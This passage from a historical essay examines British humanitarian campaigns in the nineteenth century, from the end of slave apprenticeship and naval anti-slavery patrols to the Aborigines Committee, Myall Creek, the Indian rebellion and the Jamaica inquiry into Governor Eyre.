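From August 1834 apprentices owed their masters up to 45 hours of unpaid work a week. Masters could no longer flog them, but magistrates could order floggings, and Jamaican workhouses put apprentices on treadmills. In 1837 the Quaker Joseph Sturge helped James Williams, a Jamaican apprentice, publish an account of these punishments. Campaigners told the public that it had paid £20 million and been cheated. In March 1838 a motion to end apprenticeship at once won 215 of 484 votes, although both party leaders opposed it. Another motion passed by three votes in May. The government gave in, and apprenticeship ended that August.

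Hardly any slave owners went to prison for what they had done, and most received compensation when slavery ended. In 1811 the authorities in the British Virgin Islands hanged a planter, Arthur Hodge, for murdering a slave, but his case was exceptional. Parliament made slave trading punishable by transportation in the same year.

### The navy and the ships that got through

Other countries took over much of the trade that Britain had given up. In peacetime the Royal Navy could not lawfully search a foreign ship without a treaty, and a slave ship's captain could often escape by raising the flag of a country that had not signed one. At the peak, in the 1840s, about 15 per cent of the navy's ships in commission were trying to stop the trade.

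Marginal Revolution, summarising Gwee and Tan, reports that British patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people. Domingues da Silva, Eltis and colleagues (2014), in *The Diaspora of Africans Liberated from Slave Ships in the Nineteenth Century*, count 180,969 people freed by all governments. But another 2.8 million landed in the Americas as slaves after 1807. The patrols and courts freed about 6 per cent of the captives and detained ships on fewer than a quarter of some 9,000 slaving voyages.

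Many captives died on the way to the courts that were to release them, and the survivors' freedom was often limited. From 1840 to 1862, almost 31,000 of them went from Sierra Leone and St Helena to British Caribbean colonies, whose agents were looking for plantation workers. Others walked home from Sierra Leone or farmed for themselves nearby.

Disease killed most of the sailors who died. Lester reports that campaigners for a memorial in Portsmouth count 1,587 deaths, while another count is at least 1,845 for 1825 to 1861 alone. Kaufmann and Pape's figure of about 5,000 British lives also includes soldiers and officials ashore.

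The trade ended when the buyers' governments closed their markets. In 1845 Parliament authorised the navy to seize Brazilian slave ships, and in June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned some of them. Brazil passed an effective ban that September, and the number of enslaved people imported fell from about 54,000 in 1849 to about 3,000 in 1851. British force clearly affected the timing, but Graden complains that historians who credit British warships and Brazilian statesmen tend to overlook slave resistance, which had given Brazil's rulers their own reason to fear new arrivals. The trade to Cuba continued until 1867, five years after the United States let Britain search American-flagged ships.

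### What Britain gave up, and why

Kaufmann and Pape reached their estimate of 1.8 per cent of national income a year by adding up eight kinds of loss. Ships, courts and diplomacy account for only 0.05 per cent, and compensation to owners for 0.09. The largest items are the slave trade itself, at 0.55 per cent, and lost exports to the British West Indies, at 0.54. The rest comes from dearer sugar, lost customs revenue and lost trade in carrying sugar and supplying West Africa. (The items as listed add up to 1.95 per cent, not the 1.78 given as the total, perhaps because some overlap.)

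Lester correctly objects that the memorial's supporters quote the total as if the navy had spent it, which exaggerates the cost of the patrols about 35-fold. The calculation should still include profits Britain could have kept, because it tests whether a country will act against its material interests, even if giving up the profits of a crime is not generosity. A stronger reason for caution is that the calculation depends on a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Britain's share of world sugar production fell from 55 per cent in 1805 to 15 per cent by 1850, and if Cuba and Brazil would have taken some of that share anyway, the estimate is too high.

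Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's persistence against the slave trade to its close elections. Between 1835 and 1857 the gap between the two main parties ranged from 4 to 16 per cent of the vote, less than the Dissenters' share of the electorate. In 1841 the Whig government tried to lower the duty on foreign sugar, much of it grown by slaves. Abolitionists objected, 33 Whigs deserted and the government fell. An attempt to withdraw the African patrols failed in 1850 by 232 votes to 154. Gwee and Tan explain such votes mainly by ideology, but the prime minister had threatened to resign if he lost, so some members may have voted to save the government.

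Eric Williams's decline thesis instead explains abolition by the economic decline of the sugar islands. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) he argued that American independence had damaged the islands by cutting them off from cheap supplies, that they were producing too much sugar by 1807, and that British manufacturers no longer wanted to protect them. Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that the islands were flourishing. Their share of Britain's overseas trade peaked at 21 per cent in 1803–07, and their decline came after abolition.

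Most historians now accept Drescher's point that the slave system was still valuable to Britain in 1807, but Selwyn Carrington and David Ryden have revived part of Williams's case, stressing planters' debts and a glut of sugar just before the ban. The glut may explain why the planters resisted so feebly in 1807, but not why the Commons voted for gradual abolition in 1792, when sugar was expensive. Williams is more persuasive about 1833, when the islands mattered much less to the economy, though the 1807 ban was one cause of their decline. Economic historians have become more sympathetic to his separate claim that profits from slavery helped to finance British industry.

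The Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky placed Britain's crusade against slavery "among the three or four perfectly virtuous acts" in the history of nations. David Brion Davis, a leading historian of slavery, thought him basically right, according to a review quoted on The Victorian Web. The campaign is probably the best example of public opinion overriding a country's economic interest. But the people with most to lose were few, and Parliament compensated them. The wider public opposed slavery less reliably when its own purchases were at stake. In 1846 Parliament began to equalise the sugar duties, cheap slave-grown sugar came in, and slave exports from West Africa rose to more than 78,000 a year. British mills went on spinning cotton picked by American slaves, and no government seriously considered stopping them.

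### Anti-slavery as a reason for conquest

The campaign also gave Britain a reason to use force in Africa. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) argues that the fight against the slave trade produced a new idea of intervention, in which states could use military force to uphold a humanitarian rule. The navy moved from seizing ships to burning the coastal barracks where traders held captives. In 1851 it attacked Lagos, a major slaving port, and replaced its king with one who promised to end the trade. Britain annexed the town in 1861.

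Kaufmann and Pape doubt that Britain planned any of this for profit, since the early West African bases had little commercial or naval value. By the 1880s, though, European governments were competing for African territory, and all of them could say they were fighting slavery, as Leopold II of Belgium did about the Congo. Campaigners had taught the public to demand action against African slave traders, which made it easier for the public to approve of an invasion.

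The results for slaves were mixed. Frederick Lugard cited slave raiding as a reason for conquering the Sokoto Caliphate, in what is now northern Nigeria, in 1903. The raids ended, but his officials, who feared disorder and needed the masters' help to govern, discouraged slaves from leaving. Britain did not completely abolish slavery there until 1936.

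## The Select Committee on Aborigines and the Aborigines' Protection Society, 1835–1909

After Parliament voted to end slavery, Buxton took up the cause of the people whose land British settlers were occupying. In July 1834 the Commons unanimously asked the king to secure justice for the native inhabitants of the colonies, but the request committed nobody to much. According to Nziramasanga's *A Study of the British Parliamentary Select Committee on Aborigines* (1974), members shelved his call for an inquiry. Buxton tried again on 14 July 1835, and the House appointed a select committee the next day.

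Meanwhile, war had broken out in the Cape Colony, which Britain had taken from the Dutch. Xhosa armies invaded the colony at Christmas 1834, after the Xhosa had spent years losing land and cattle to the colonists. Buxton had been corresponding since 1827 with John Philip, who directed the London Missionary Society's work there. *'An Incontrovertible Right to their own Soil'*, a chapter on the committee, traces the inquiry to concerns about the Cape. Philip could find witnesses for Buxton to question as the committee's chairman.

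### What the witnesses said

Most of the witnesses were missionaries, soldiers and officials, and no Aboriginal Australian testified. Philip also brought two African converts to London: Jan Tzatzoe, a Xhosa chief, and Andries Stoffels, a church deacon from the Khoekhoe, the herding people colonists called Hottentots. A committee member asked Stoffels whether the Africans in his native district had considered themselves part of the European colony. "They thought it was their own country," he replied, according to the transcript in One More Voice's *"Minutes of Evidence" (Excerpt)*.

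The army officers' evidence was probably the hardest to dismiss. Andries Stockenström, a former frontier official, explained how patrols recovered stolen cattle. A farmer could lead soldiers along any trail to a Xhosa homestead, where they took as many animals as he said he had lost. If the owners resisted, the patrol treated them as enemies. Some farmers later found that their cattle had strayed. Xhosa men had told Stockenström that "for every cow you take from our country you make a thief".

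Captain Aitchison had received orders in November 1833 to expel the chief Maqoma and his people from land where their crops were still green. His commander asked Cape Town to wait for the harvest, but Cape Town flatly ordered him to proceed. Nobody had told Aitchison the reason, so he could not give Maqoma one. A Boer farmer nearby said he had never lost an animal while Maqoma's people lived there. The army let them return in February 1834, then sent them away again. In October another officer watched soldiers burn their huts, and Maqoma asked him, "When am I to have my country again?" The war began about two months later.

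### The report and its three versions

The committee's report of June 1837 declared that native inhabitants had "an incontrovertible right to their own soil" and reviewed the colonies one by one. It concluded that the British had exterminated the native people of Newfoundland. In Van Diemen's Land (now Tasmania), the government had removed nearly all the survivors to a small island.

The committee was much gentler with individuals. In Western Australia in 1834, Governor James Stirling's horsemen had charged a group of Aboriginal people without trying to talk first. By his own account they killed fifteen, though later estimates are often higher. The committee regretted such indiscriminate punishment, then said it was happy to learn that his general policy was conciliatory. In discussing the Cape, it said it blamed a system and not the colonists or the soldiers. It was more willing to act against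 Europeans whom nobody in authority would defend. According to a summary by APO, an Australian policy library, it recommended prosecuting renegade whalers, sailors and escaped convicts.

The Parliamentary Select Committee's first suggestion was that the executive, meaning ministers in London and their governors, should be responsible for protecting native people. Settlers in almost every colony had disputes with native people, so a settler parliament would be judging its own case. The committee also wanted limits on labour contracts, a ban on selling native people spirits, tighter control over buying their land, and official protectors in Australia. It thought the only effective remedy was to spread Christianity while preserving native people's civil rights. The secretaries of three missionary societies had urged it to put conversion first, and published their evidence as *Christianity the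 Means of Civilization* (Coates, Beecham and Ellis, 1837).

Three versions of the report circulated. The official one was the House of Commons' *Report from the Select Committee on Aborigines (British Settlements)*, printed with the minutes of evidence. The new Aborigines' Protection Society issued an extended edition, which added its own comments and restored material cut from the official text. In 1838 the Quakers published a short version, the Meeting for Sufferings' *Information Respecting the Aborigines in the British Colonies*, which consisted mostly of extracts about South Africa. Its preface called the comforting idea that native peoples simply died out a "voluntary self-delusion".

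Edmonds and Laidlaw, in *The curious colonial afterlife of the 1837 Select Committee Report on Aborigines*, traced the Society's edition of the report to Australia. In August 1838 James Backhouse, a Quaker in Cape Town, posted it to at least 26 influential people in Australia. He believed that settlers would fear exposure if they simply knew the Society existed, and that this would protect Aboriginal people. The recipients included police magistrates, clergymen and large landowners, and two had been closely involved in the capture and killing of Aboriginal leaders in Western Australia. Three recipients helped found a Sydney branch of the Society that October, but many, including some Quakers and clergymen, went on to take a great deal of Aboriginal land.

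### The order to give up Xhosa land

The campaigners' one quick success came before the report. In 1835 Sir Benjamin D'Urban, the governor of the Cape, had annexed a large territory from the Xhosa. During the fighting, soldiers shot the Xhosa king Hintsa as he tried to escape their custody, and mutilated his body. On 26 December Lord Glenelg, the colonial secretary, wrote to D'Urban that the Xhosa had ample justification for going to war, and told him to prepare to return the land unless he could give a good reason for keeping it. D'Urban argued and delayed, but Britain gave up the territory in late 1836, and Glenelg dismissed him the following year.

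The timing suggests that the campaign mattered. Buxton examined Stockenström on 14 August 1835, according to *Buxton to Anna Gurney and an announcement from the Anti-Slavery Society*, an entry in the Bodleian Library's catalogue. (Gurney, a relative of Buxton, did much of the research and drafting for the committee's report, as Laidlaw has shown elsewhere.) Another entry, *Notices of Motions by Buxton for papers relating to the Xhosa War*, shows that Buxton also gave notice of motions in September for papers on the war and Hintsa's death. That autumn D'Urban's envoy in London told D'Urban that the Colonial Office was sounding out the evangelicals. *The Glenelg-D'Urban Dispute* describes a set of unsigned letters that attacked D'Urban's policy and are mentioned in Glenelg's despatch.

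But Glenelg was an evangelical himself and needed less persuading than most ministers. He also had a financial reason to give way. The committee put the cost of the war at £241,884, far more than it thought the conquered land was worth, and keeping the territory would have meant paying for a garrison. There were both moral and financial reasons for the decision, as there had been for some of Charles V's reforms.

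It lasted about eleven years, until Britain fought the Xhosa again in 1846–47 and annexed much of the same land. In 1851, during the next war, members of the Commons discussed another inquiry in a debate recorded as UK Parliament's *The Kaffir War* (the first word was the colonists' name for the Xhosa and is now a racial insult). One member objected that an inquiry would only repeat the evidence of the Aborigines Committee, which already filled two folio volumes in the library of the House.

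### A small society with a large subject

Thomas Hodgkin, a Quaker physician, formed the Aborigines' Protection Society in 1837, with Buxton as its president. Membership cost a guinea a year. The Society's income was usually a few hundred pounds, while the Church Missionary Society was raising close to £100,000. The Spectator's *The British and Foreign Aborigines Protection Society*, a notice of December 1837, remarked that the Society's labours "have not been very influential" but recommended that it go on publishing. The notice also backed the Society against the Select Committee, which had advised against making treaties with native tribes because the two sides were so unequal. The Society thought this absurd, since a treaty at least recognised that the tribes had something to cede.

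With so little money, the Society depended on correspondents in the colonies. It published their reports in its journal, wrote to the Colonial Office, sent deputations to ministers and gave friendly members of Parliament questions to ask. Quaker efforts over Canada show how little such methods could achieve. In 1836 the governor of Upper Canada, Sir Francis Bond Head, induced the Saugeen people to give up 1.5 million acres, according to the Meeting for Sufferings, without even a pretence of payment. He planned to move them and other nations to rocky islands in Lake Huron. Two Quakers met the colonial secretary, who assured them the government would try to protect Indian rights. But the removals had already begun, and the land cession stood.

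The Society wanted colonisation to proceed lawfully, by purchase and treaty, with equal rights in court. It rarely opposed colonisation itself. Edmonds and Laidlaw write that Hodgkin and Backhouse imagined a "humane" settler colony in which native people would claim their rights from virtuous neighbours. The Society later supported the annexation of Fiji, hoping that British officials would control the settlers there better than the settlers controlled themselves. By the 1890s it was also attacking Leopold's rule in the Congo. It merged with the Anti-Slavery Society in 1909.

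### Myall Creek

In July 1837 Glenelg instructed the governor of New South Wales that Aboriginal people were British subjects, and that officials must investigate their violent deaths as they would anyone else's. The following January, mounted police under Major James Nunn killed an unknown number of Aboriginal people, probably dozens, at Waterloo Creek in the north of the colony. An inquiry led to no charges.

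On 10 June 1838 eleven stockmen rode up to a cattle station at Myall Creek, in the same region, and Charles Kilmeister, a convict stockman who worked there, joined them. All twelve were convicts or former convicts except their leader, John Fleming, a free settler's son. The men tied up about 28 Wirrayaraay people, mostly women, children and old men, who had been camping there peacefully for weeks. They led them away, killed them, mostly with swords, and later burned the bodies. William Hobbs, the station's superintendent, returned, found the remains and reported the killings. George Gipps, the new governor, sent a magistrate, who arrested everyone but Fleming.

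Local landowners paid for the defence, and the *Sydney Herald* campaigned against the prosecution. On 15 November a jury took less than half an hour to acquit all eleven defendants of murdering an old man known as Daddy. Another newspaper reported that one juror had known they were guilty but would never see a white man suffer for killing a black one. The attorney-general, John Plunkett, kept the men in custody and charged seven with murdering a child. A second jury convicted all seven, and the authorities hanged them on 18 December.

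Plunkett hoped to try the other four with the evidence of Davey, an Aboriginal man who had worked at the station. Courts could not accept testimony from someone unable to swear a Christian oath, so the court allowed time for Davey to receive religious instruction. He disappeared, and the four went free. Hobbs lost his job. Fleming was never caught and died a respected farmer and churchwarden.

According to their gaoler, the seven confessed and said they had not known they were breaking the law, because such killings were so common. London heard of the trials only after the hangings, so British opinion can have influenced the case only through the instructions London had already given Gipps. Those instructions gave him and Plunkett a reason to persist, but a different governor might have let the first verdict stand. Much also depended on Hobbs, who had reported the crime, and on a convict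 hut-keeper willing to testify against other white men.

The hangings infuriated settlers, and some concluded that they needed to hide killings more carefully. In 1842 someone poisoned flour at Kilcoy station, in what is now Queensland, and at least thirty people reportedly died. Nobody stood trial. In a letter home in 1846, Henry Meyrick, a young squatter in Gippsland, described the shooting of men, women and children there and wrote that these things were "kept very secret as the penalty would certainly be hanging". Meyrick had protested at every station he visited, but he named no one to the authorities.

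Fear of hanging probably made some stockmen hold back. No one can know how many people it saved, because an attack that never happened leaves no record. But no Australian court is known to have hanged anyone for a massacre of Aboriginal people since.

### The protectors at Port Phillip

The protectors the committee had recommended began work in 1839 in the Port Phillip District, now the state of Victoria. George Augustus Robinson, who had organised the removals in Van Diemen's Land, and his four assistants were responsible for an area about the size of Great Britain. They could travel with Aboriginal groups, act as magistrates, take statements about killings, help defendants in court and hand out small amounts of food. They also set up stations where people could live and farm.

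They could not stop squatters from occupying the land, because the government was licensing them to do so. They had no police of their own. Their best witnesses were Aboriginal people, who could not testify in court, and the British government was partly to blame for this. In 1839 the New South Wales legislature passed an act to admit Aboriginal evidence, but the British government disallowed it. When Parliament permitted such laws in 1843, the colonial legislature rejected them, and New South Wales did not admit the evidence until 1876.

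Charles Sievwright, one of the assistant protectors, investigated several killings in the west of the district, and local squatters hated him for it. In 1842 white men shot a group of sleeping women and a child near one of his camps. A year later a jury acquitted three men of the murders. The protectors' journals are now among the best records of the violence, but they rarely led to a conviction. The historian Richard Broome has estimated that settlers killed about 1,000 of Victoria's roughly 10,000 Aboriginal people, and disease probably killed many more.

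In 1845 the colony's legislature held its own inquiry, which Hunter Living Histories' *Condition of the Aborigines (1845)* (2018) reproduces in full. Mahroot, an Aboriginal man from Botany Bay, testified that only he and three women survived from his people. By then settlers were electing most of the legislature. Another of its committees recommended closing the protectorate, which ended in 1849.

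### Counting the massacres

The best attempt to count the larger killings is the University of Newcastle's map of colonial frontier massacres, which the historian Lyndall Ryan began publishing in 2017. It covers 1788 to 1930 and defines a massacre as the deliberate killing of six or more relatively undefended people in one operation. Ryan chose six because many Aboriginal camps had about twenty people, and a group that lost nearly a third of its members might not survive. Each entry lists its sources and a rating of their reliability. The map records more than 400 massacres of Aboriginal people, with over 10,000 deaths.

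The massacres continued after Myall Creek. The 1840s had one of the highest counts of any decade, and killings remained frequent through the 1860s, 1870s and 1880s as settlers moved into the north and west. Police and other government agents took part in about half of the massacres on the map.

This doesn't prove that the hangings had no effect. Settlers and their sheep spread over a vast new area in the 1840s, so the number of massacres could have risen even if each settler had become less likely to kill. The map also leaves out killings of fewer than six people, which may account for most of the deaths, so it may miss any shift from large massacres to small ones. If settlers did hide their crimes better after 1838, the later figures will be too low. Critics also dispute some of the entries and death tolls. The figures are good enough to reject the idea that prosecution and protection ended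 the killing, but they cannot show how much worse it would have been without them.

### Settlers with votes

Most of the Australian colonies gained responsible government in 1855–56, Queensland at its creation in 1859, and Western Australia in 1890. London could dismiss a governor, as Glenelg had dismissed D'Urban, but it could not dismiss the new colonial ministers. Most settler men could soon vote, while very few Aboriginal people did. Colonial governments now answered to a settler public, many of whom wanted Aboriginal land. Michael Mann draws on cases like these in a general argument linking settler democracy to murder.

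The British government had ignored the committee's advice, which would have been difficult to follow. Britain had lost a war with the American colonists over self-government, and its politicians did not want to pay for garrisons in colonies that could govern themselves. The British public didn't ask them to, because few voters in England cared enough about Aboriginal people to risk a quarrel with relatives who had emigrated.

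Queensland inherited the Native Police, which New South Wales had founded in 1848. White officers commanded Aboriginal troopers, usually recruited from distant districts so that they had no ties to the people they attacked. The officers' reports called killing "dispersal". In 1861 a committee of the Queensland parliament heard evidence of indiscriminate shootings but recommended keeping the force. Lieutenant Frederick Wheeler, who had testified about his methods, stayed in the service. In 1876 he was charged with murder over the death of an Aboriginal man who had been flogged, but he fled while on bail.

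Raymond Evans and Robert Ørsted-Jensen estimated in 2014 that the Native Police killed about 41,000 people. They extrapolated from a small number of surviving patrol records, and other historians prefer lower figures. Even a much smaller total would make the force one of the main causes of violent death on the Australian frontier.

Some colonists objected to Queensland's Native Police. In 1880 *The Queenslander*, a Brisbane weekly, ran a campaign against the force and printed letters from people who had seen the killings. Other readers wrote in to defend the killings. The colony's parliament refused to hold a royal commission, and the force kept operating into the twentieth century.

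The British government still had some power over territory that settlers did not yet control. In 1883 Queensland tried to annex part of New Guinea. Sir Arthur Gordon, a senior colonial governor, warned Gladstone privately that educated Queenslanders talked about murdering natives as they would about a day's sport. The Aborigines' Protection Society also objected. The British government refused to recognise the annexation, though worries about cost and other powers also influenced its decision. Britain declared its own protectorate over the area the next year.

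Britain tried to keep a small safeguard for Aboriginal people in Western Australia. The colony's 1890 constitution reserved £5,000 a year for their welfare, or 1 per cent of revenue once the colony was richer, under a board that local ministers did not control. The colonists resented this as an insult, and their government campaigned for its removal until Britain gave way in 1897.

New Zealand began with advantages that the Australian colonies lacked. British officials signed the Treaty of Waitangi with Māori chiefs in 1840 and appointed protectors, though a new governor abolished their department in 1846. Settlers gained responsible government in 1856, but the governor at first kept control of Māori affairs. In 1863 British troops invaded the Waikato, a Māori stronghold, and the colonial parliament passed a law to confiscate land from "rebels". The Society protested and the colonial secretary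 disliked the law, but he let it stand, and the colony took about three million acres.

Even so, Māori kept more land and political power than Aboriginal Australians did, and gained four seats in parliament in 1867. Māori had won battles against British regulars, which made conquest expensive and gave the British government a strong reason to withdraw its troops. Their military strength probably restrained the settlers more than the campaigners in London did.

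### A check on settlers, or a way to take the land

Henry Reynolds is the best-known historian to argue that the humanitarians achieved something real. He stresses that the Colonial Office of the 1830s and 1840s recognised Aboriginal rights in land and tried to make settlers respect them. In 1848 it insisted that pastoral leases should not shut Aboriginal people out of their hunting grounds. Settlers mostly ignored this, but partly because of this history, the High Court of Australia decided in 1996 that pastoral leases did not necessarily extinguish native title. APO also says the 1837 report had a major impact on debates about how the colonies should treat Aboriginal people.

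Other historians see protection as part of taking the land. Alan Lester and Fae Dussart have argued that humanitarian government developed alongside colonisation and helped make it seem legitimate. Samuel Furphy and Amanda Nettelbeck, who edited the book containing Edmonds and Laidlaw's study, point out that officials combined protection with coercion, and that some protective measures created new forms of violence. A protector who persuaded people to live on a station kept them away from the squatters' guns but also removed them from land the squatters wanted.

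Much of the support for this second view comes from later laws. In 1869 Victoria authorised a protection board to decide where Aboriginal people could live and work, and to control the care of their children. Queensland's act of 1897 let officials send people to reserves and control their employment. These laws used the committee's language, but the committee had warned against trusting the colonial parliaments that passed them. The earlier protectors were weak because London gave them few powers and went on selling and leasing the land. Settlers also worked hard to get rid of the protectors, so it seems unfair to say they simply served the settlers.

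## The Indian rebellion of 1857 and the Jamaica inquiry of 1866

The people who demanded violence in Australia were mostly settlers living near the victims. In 1857 much of the public in Britain also demanded violence, while Lord Canning, the governor-general of India, tried to limit it.

On 10 May 1857, sepoys (Indian soldiers of the East India Company's army) mutinied at Meerut, killed Europeans there and marched to Delhi. Many sepoys believed that the cartridges for a new rifle were greased with cow and pig fat, which would defile Hindus and Muslims. The year before, the Company had also annexed the kingdom of Oudh, home to some 40,000 of its soldiers. The mutiny soon became a rebellion across much of northern India.

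### The reports from India

Letters from India took about six weeks to reach Britain. In *Public Perceptions of 1857*, a study of the British press during the rebellion, Merritt finds that newspapers at first expected the rebellion to end quickly. One women's weekly wrote that the next mail would probably report that Delhi had fallen and its king had been shot.

Then news came from Cawnpore, where the British garrison had surrendered in June on a promise of safe passage and the rebels had killed most of the men. In July, as a British column approached, the captors killed about 200 women and children and threw the bodies down a well.

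Newspapers also printed stories of rape, mutilation and crucifixion, many of them from people who had seen nothing of the kind. Speakers told audiences that mutilated women and children were arriving in England. A relief committee searched for these survivors for six weeks or more and could not find one, a member of parliament told the Commons early in 1858 (Hansard, *Papers Moved For*). In the same debate Ross Mangles, a director of the Company, said that people in Delhi had assured a man who wrote to *The Times* as "Judex" that the outrages had taken place at Cawnpore, while people in Cawnpore had assured him they had happened at Delhi. An officer had also told Mangles that the famous messages on the wall of the women's prison at Cawnpore were written after British troops arrived.

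These corrections came too late to calm the public. Merritt thinks they also had little effect on the press, perhaps because the killings at Cawnpore were real and made the other stories easy to believe.

### "Clemency" Canning

In a resolution of 31 July 1857, Canning's government told its officials to distinguish between kinds of rebel. A sepoy who had murdered his officers deserved death, but one who had run home in fear might not. The resolution asked officials not to carry "measures of extreme severity" to excess.

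When news of this reached Britain, much of the press was furious. *The Times* printed the view that Indians saw leniency as a sign of fear. A women's paper ran a report welcoming the killing of Delhi residents by British troops taking the city, though these residents were not mutineers and had trusted in British mercy. The same paper had earlier objected to men killing in the name of women, but it later joined the demand for severe punishment. Charles Dickens wrote to a friend that October that, if he commanded in India, he would do his utmost to exterminate the race responsible for the cruelties. A few papers, including the *Illustrated London News*, and the Conservative politician Benjamin Disraeli called for justice instead of revenge. Merritt's sample consists mainly of papers for middle- and upper-class readers, so it is a poorer guide to what working people thought.

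*Punch* magazine mocked the governor-general in a cartoon that Allingham and Landow's *The Clemency of Canning* dates to 24 October. Two weeks later it drew him protecting a "poor sepoy". The Victorian Web's *Too "Civil" By Half* takes this second cartoon as evidence of how much the popular press wanted vengeance. Europeans in Calcutta petitioned for his recall. Ministers declined to publish the petition because it had not come through the usual channel, according to NCSE's *Imperial Parliament*, a parliamentary report from that December.

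Canning complained to Queen Victoria of a "rabid and indiscriminate vindictiveness" among the English in India, and said those who had suffered least were the loudest. According to the British Library's *Letter from Queen Victoria, Windsor Castle*, she replied that she shared his sorrow and indignation at the public's attitude to Indians. She also thought no punishment could be severe enough for the guilty.

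Canning was less gentle than his nickname suggests. His government had passed the emergency laws under which officials hanged people after summary trials. When a subordinate offered an amnesty to mutineers who laid down their arms, Canning made him withdraw it, as a minister confirmed to Parliament in July 1857 (Hansard). Even the resolution of 31 July said officials restoring order in a district should begin with enough severity to "strike terror".

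### Whether Canning's orders were obeyed

Opinion in Britain cannot have caused the first reprisals. Colonel James Neill's men were hanging people at Benares and Allahabad in June, before the women were killed at Cawnpore and when news of the mutiny had barely reached London. A demand for vengeance printed in London in September would not have reached northern India until about November. By then British troops had retaken Delhi and killed many of its inhabitants.

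The public in Britain probably did more to protect the killers afterwards. On 1 August Frederick Cooper, an official in the Punjab, had 237 captured sepoys shot, all from a regiment that had been disarmed before it fled. Another 45 died in the crowded room where he had locked them up. His superiors congratulated him, and he published a book describing what he had done. An officer whose letter reached the British press told readers not to worry about the governor-general's proclamations, because "we do not care one straw for them".

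Charles Buxton, an MP and the son of Thomas Fowell Buxton, read that letter to the Commons in 1858. He also read one from an officer who reported that wherever someone had damaged the telegraph, the British hanged the head man of the nearest village. Buxton called this murder and asked the House to support Canning against his own subordinates. Another MP complained of "morbid sensibility" towards the sepoys. Mangles denied that anyone had been hanged merely on suspicion of disaffection. The minister who replied said the government had sent no special instructions about martial law, which it normally left to the men on the spot. He thought the reports of terrible executions must be exaggerated.

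The Company's directors endorsed Canning's policy in May 1858, according to Hansard. That November, when the Crown took over the government of India from the Company, the Queen offered to pardon rebels who had not taken part in murdering British subjects. Executions declined, but by then the British had mostly won the war. Canning's orders may have saved many people in districts where officials obeyed them, but it is impossible to say how many because nobody has a reliable count of the Indians the British killed.

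### Morant Bay

Jamaica's former slaves had been free since 1838, but planters still dominated the island's elected Assembly, and fewer than 2,000 people out of about 440,000 could vote. In January 1865 Edward Underhill, the secretary of the Baptist Missionary Society, wrote to Edward Cardwell, the colonial secretary, about the island's poverty and bad government. Underhill recalls in *Tragedy of Morant Bay* that the Colonial Office sent the letter to Jamaica for the governor to answer. The governor, Edward Eyre, had explored Australia and served there as a protector of Aborigines, and had a reputation for treating them well. He blamed Jamaica's poverty mainly on laziness.

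On 11 October Paul Bogle, a Baptist deacon, led several hundred people to the courthouse at Morant Bay, in the east of the island. They were angry about low wages, land and unfair magistrates. Volunteer militiamen fired and killed seven of them. The crowd burned the courthouse and killed 18 people, including the chief magistrate. Others attacked plantations over the next two days.

Eyre's officials reported atrocities much as officials in India had. An official despatch in The Gazette repeated a story that the rebels had cut out a clergyman's tongue while he was alive. Bleby's *Reign of Terror*, which criticised Eyre's conduct, called the reports of mutilation false and the outbreak a local riot.

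Eyre proclaimed martial law in the surrounding county, except for the city of Kingston, and kept it in force for a month. His troops met no organised resistance. They shot people, burned houses and held courts martial that hanged prisoners by the dozen.

George William Gordon, a landowner and member of the Assembly, was the son of a white planter and an enslaved woman. He had denounced Eyre's government for years. Eyre thought Gordon had planned the rising, though Gordon had been in or near Kingston when it began. Martial law did not apply in Kingston, so Eyre had him taken by warship to Morant Bay. Three junior officers tried him on 21 October, and soldiers hanged him two days later.

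### The Royal Commission

The news divided Britain far more evenly than Cawnpore had. According to History Revealed's *Jamaica's Morant Bay Rebellion*, the secretary of the British and Foreign Anti-Slavery Society published a letter Gordon had written to his wife before he died. Campaigners could present him as a Christian martyr. He was also a British subject and a legislator, and a political enemy had moved him out of reach of the ordinary courts, so people with little sympathy for Jamaican labourers had a reason to care about the case.

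The Liberal government suspended Eyre and sent a Royal Commission of three, led by Sir Henry Storks, a soldier and colonial governor. The commissioners took evidence in Jamaica early in 1866. Cardwell told the Commons in May that the material he had so far would fill 1,500 to 2,000 pages, as Hansard records. Their count, reprinted by The Victorian Web, was as follows:

| What officials, soldiers and their allies did | Number |
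|---|---|
| Put people to death | 439 |
| Flogged people, many of them women | at least 600 |
| Burned dwellings | 1,000 |

According to Papers Past's *The Insurrection in Jamaica*, a newspaper report of August 1866, the commissioners found that the rising had begun as planned resistance to lawful authority, and that its causes included a desire for rent-free land and a lack of confidence in the courts. They praised Eyre's "skill and promptitude, and vigor" in the early stages and thought the disorder might have spread if he had been slower. But they also concluded that he had kept martial law in force too long, that the death penalty had been "unnecessarily frequent", and that the burning of the houses was "wanton and cruel". They called the floggings reckless, and those at the village of Bath, where the whips had wire twisted into the cords, "positively barbarous". The Spectator remarked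 that there was "no piano-wire in the lash of the Commissioners"; it thought their findings fair but their censure much too soft.

Cardwell agreed with the commissioners that the evidence against Gordon had been "wholly insufficient". He pointed out that Eyre could have kept Gordon safely on the ship until an ordinary court was ready to try him. He did not hold Eyre directly responsible for the excesses of the courts martial, but blamed him for failing to find out what they were doing, and Eyre did not return as governor.

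### The attempt to punish Eyre

Opponents of Eyre had formed the Jamaica Committee in December 1865, with Charles Buxton as its chairman. Its members included the radical politician John Bright and the philosopher John Stuart Mill, who was then in Parliament. Charles Darwin and several other leading scientists supported it. In July 1866 the Commons accepted a motion by Buxton deploring the excessive punishments. Buxton resigned as chairman because he thought prosecuting Eyre for murder would be unjust and would probably win him sympathy, and Mill took over. The new Conservative government refused to prosecute, so the Committee decided to prosecute privately, as English law allowed.

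Mill thought the case would decide whether the law or the army governed British subjects. This helps explain why the Committee concentrated on Gordon. Eyre had moved him from a place under ordinary law to one under martial law, so his death raised a clear legal question. Each of the other killings, by contrast, would have needed its own witnesses and defendant.

Eyre's supporters gave him a banquet when he landed at Southampton in August 1866, while protesters gathered outside. The historian Thomas Carlyle, who had argued in 1849 that black Jamaicans should be forced to work, then helped lead a defence fund. Dickens, the poet Alfred Tennyson and the critic John Ruskin also backed Eyre. They argued that he had saved the island's white minority from a massacre and that no governor would act firmly in an emergency if he might hang for it. The memory of India probably made their argument more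 persuasive. The commissioners' praise for Eyre's speed also gave it some support, but the argument could hardly justify hanging people weeks after the fighting had ended. Admirers of General Reginald Dyer likewise raised money for him after the Amritsar massacre of 1919.

The Committee failed at every stage:

- In March 1867 it charged Eyre as an accessory to Gordon's murder. He was living in Shropshire, and the local magistrates refused to send him for trial.
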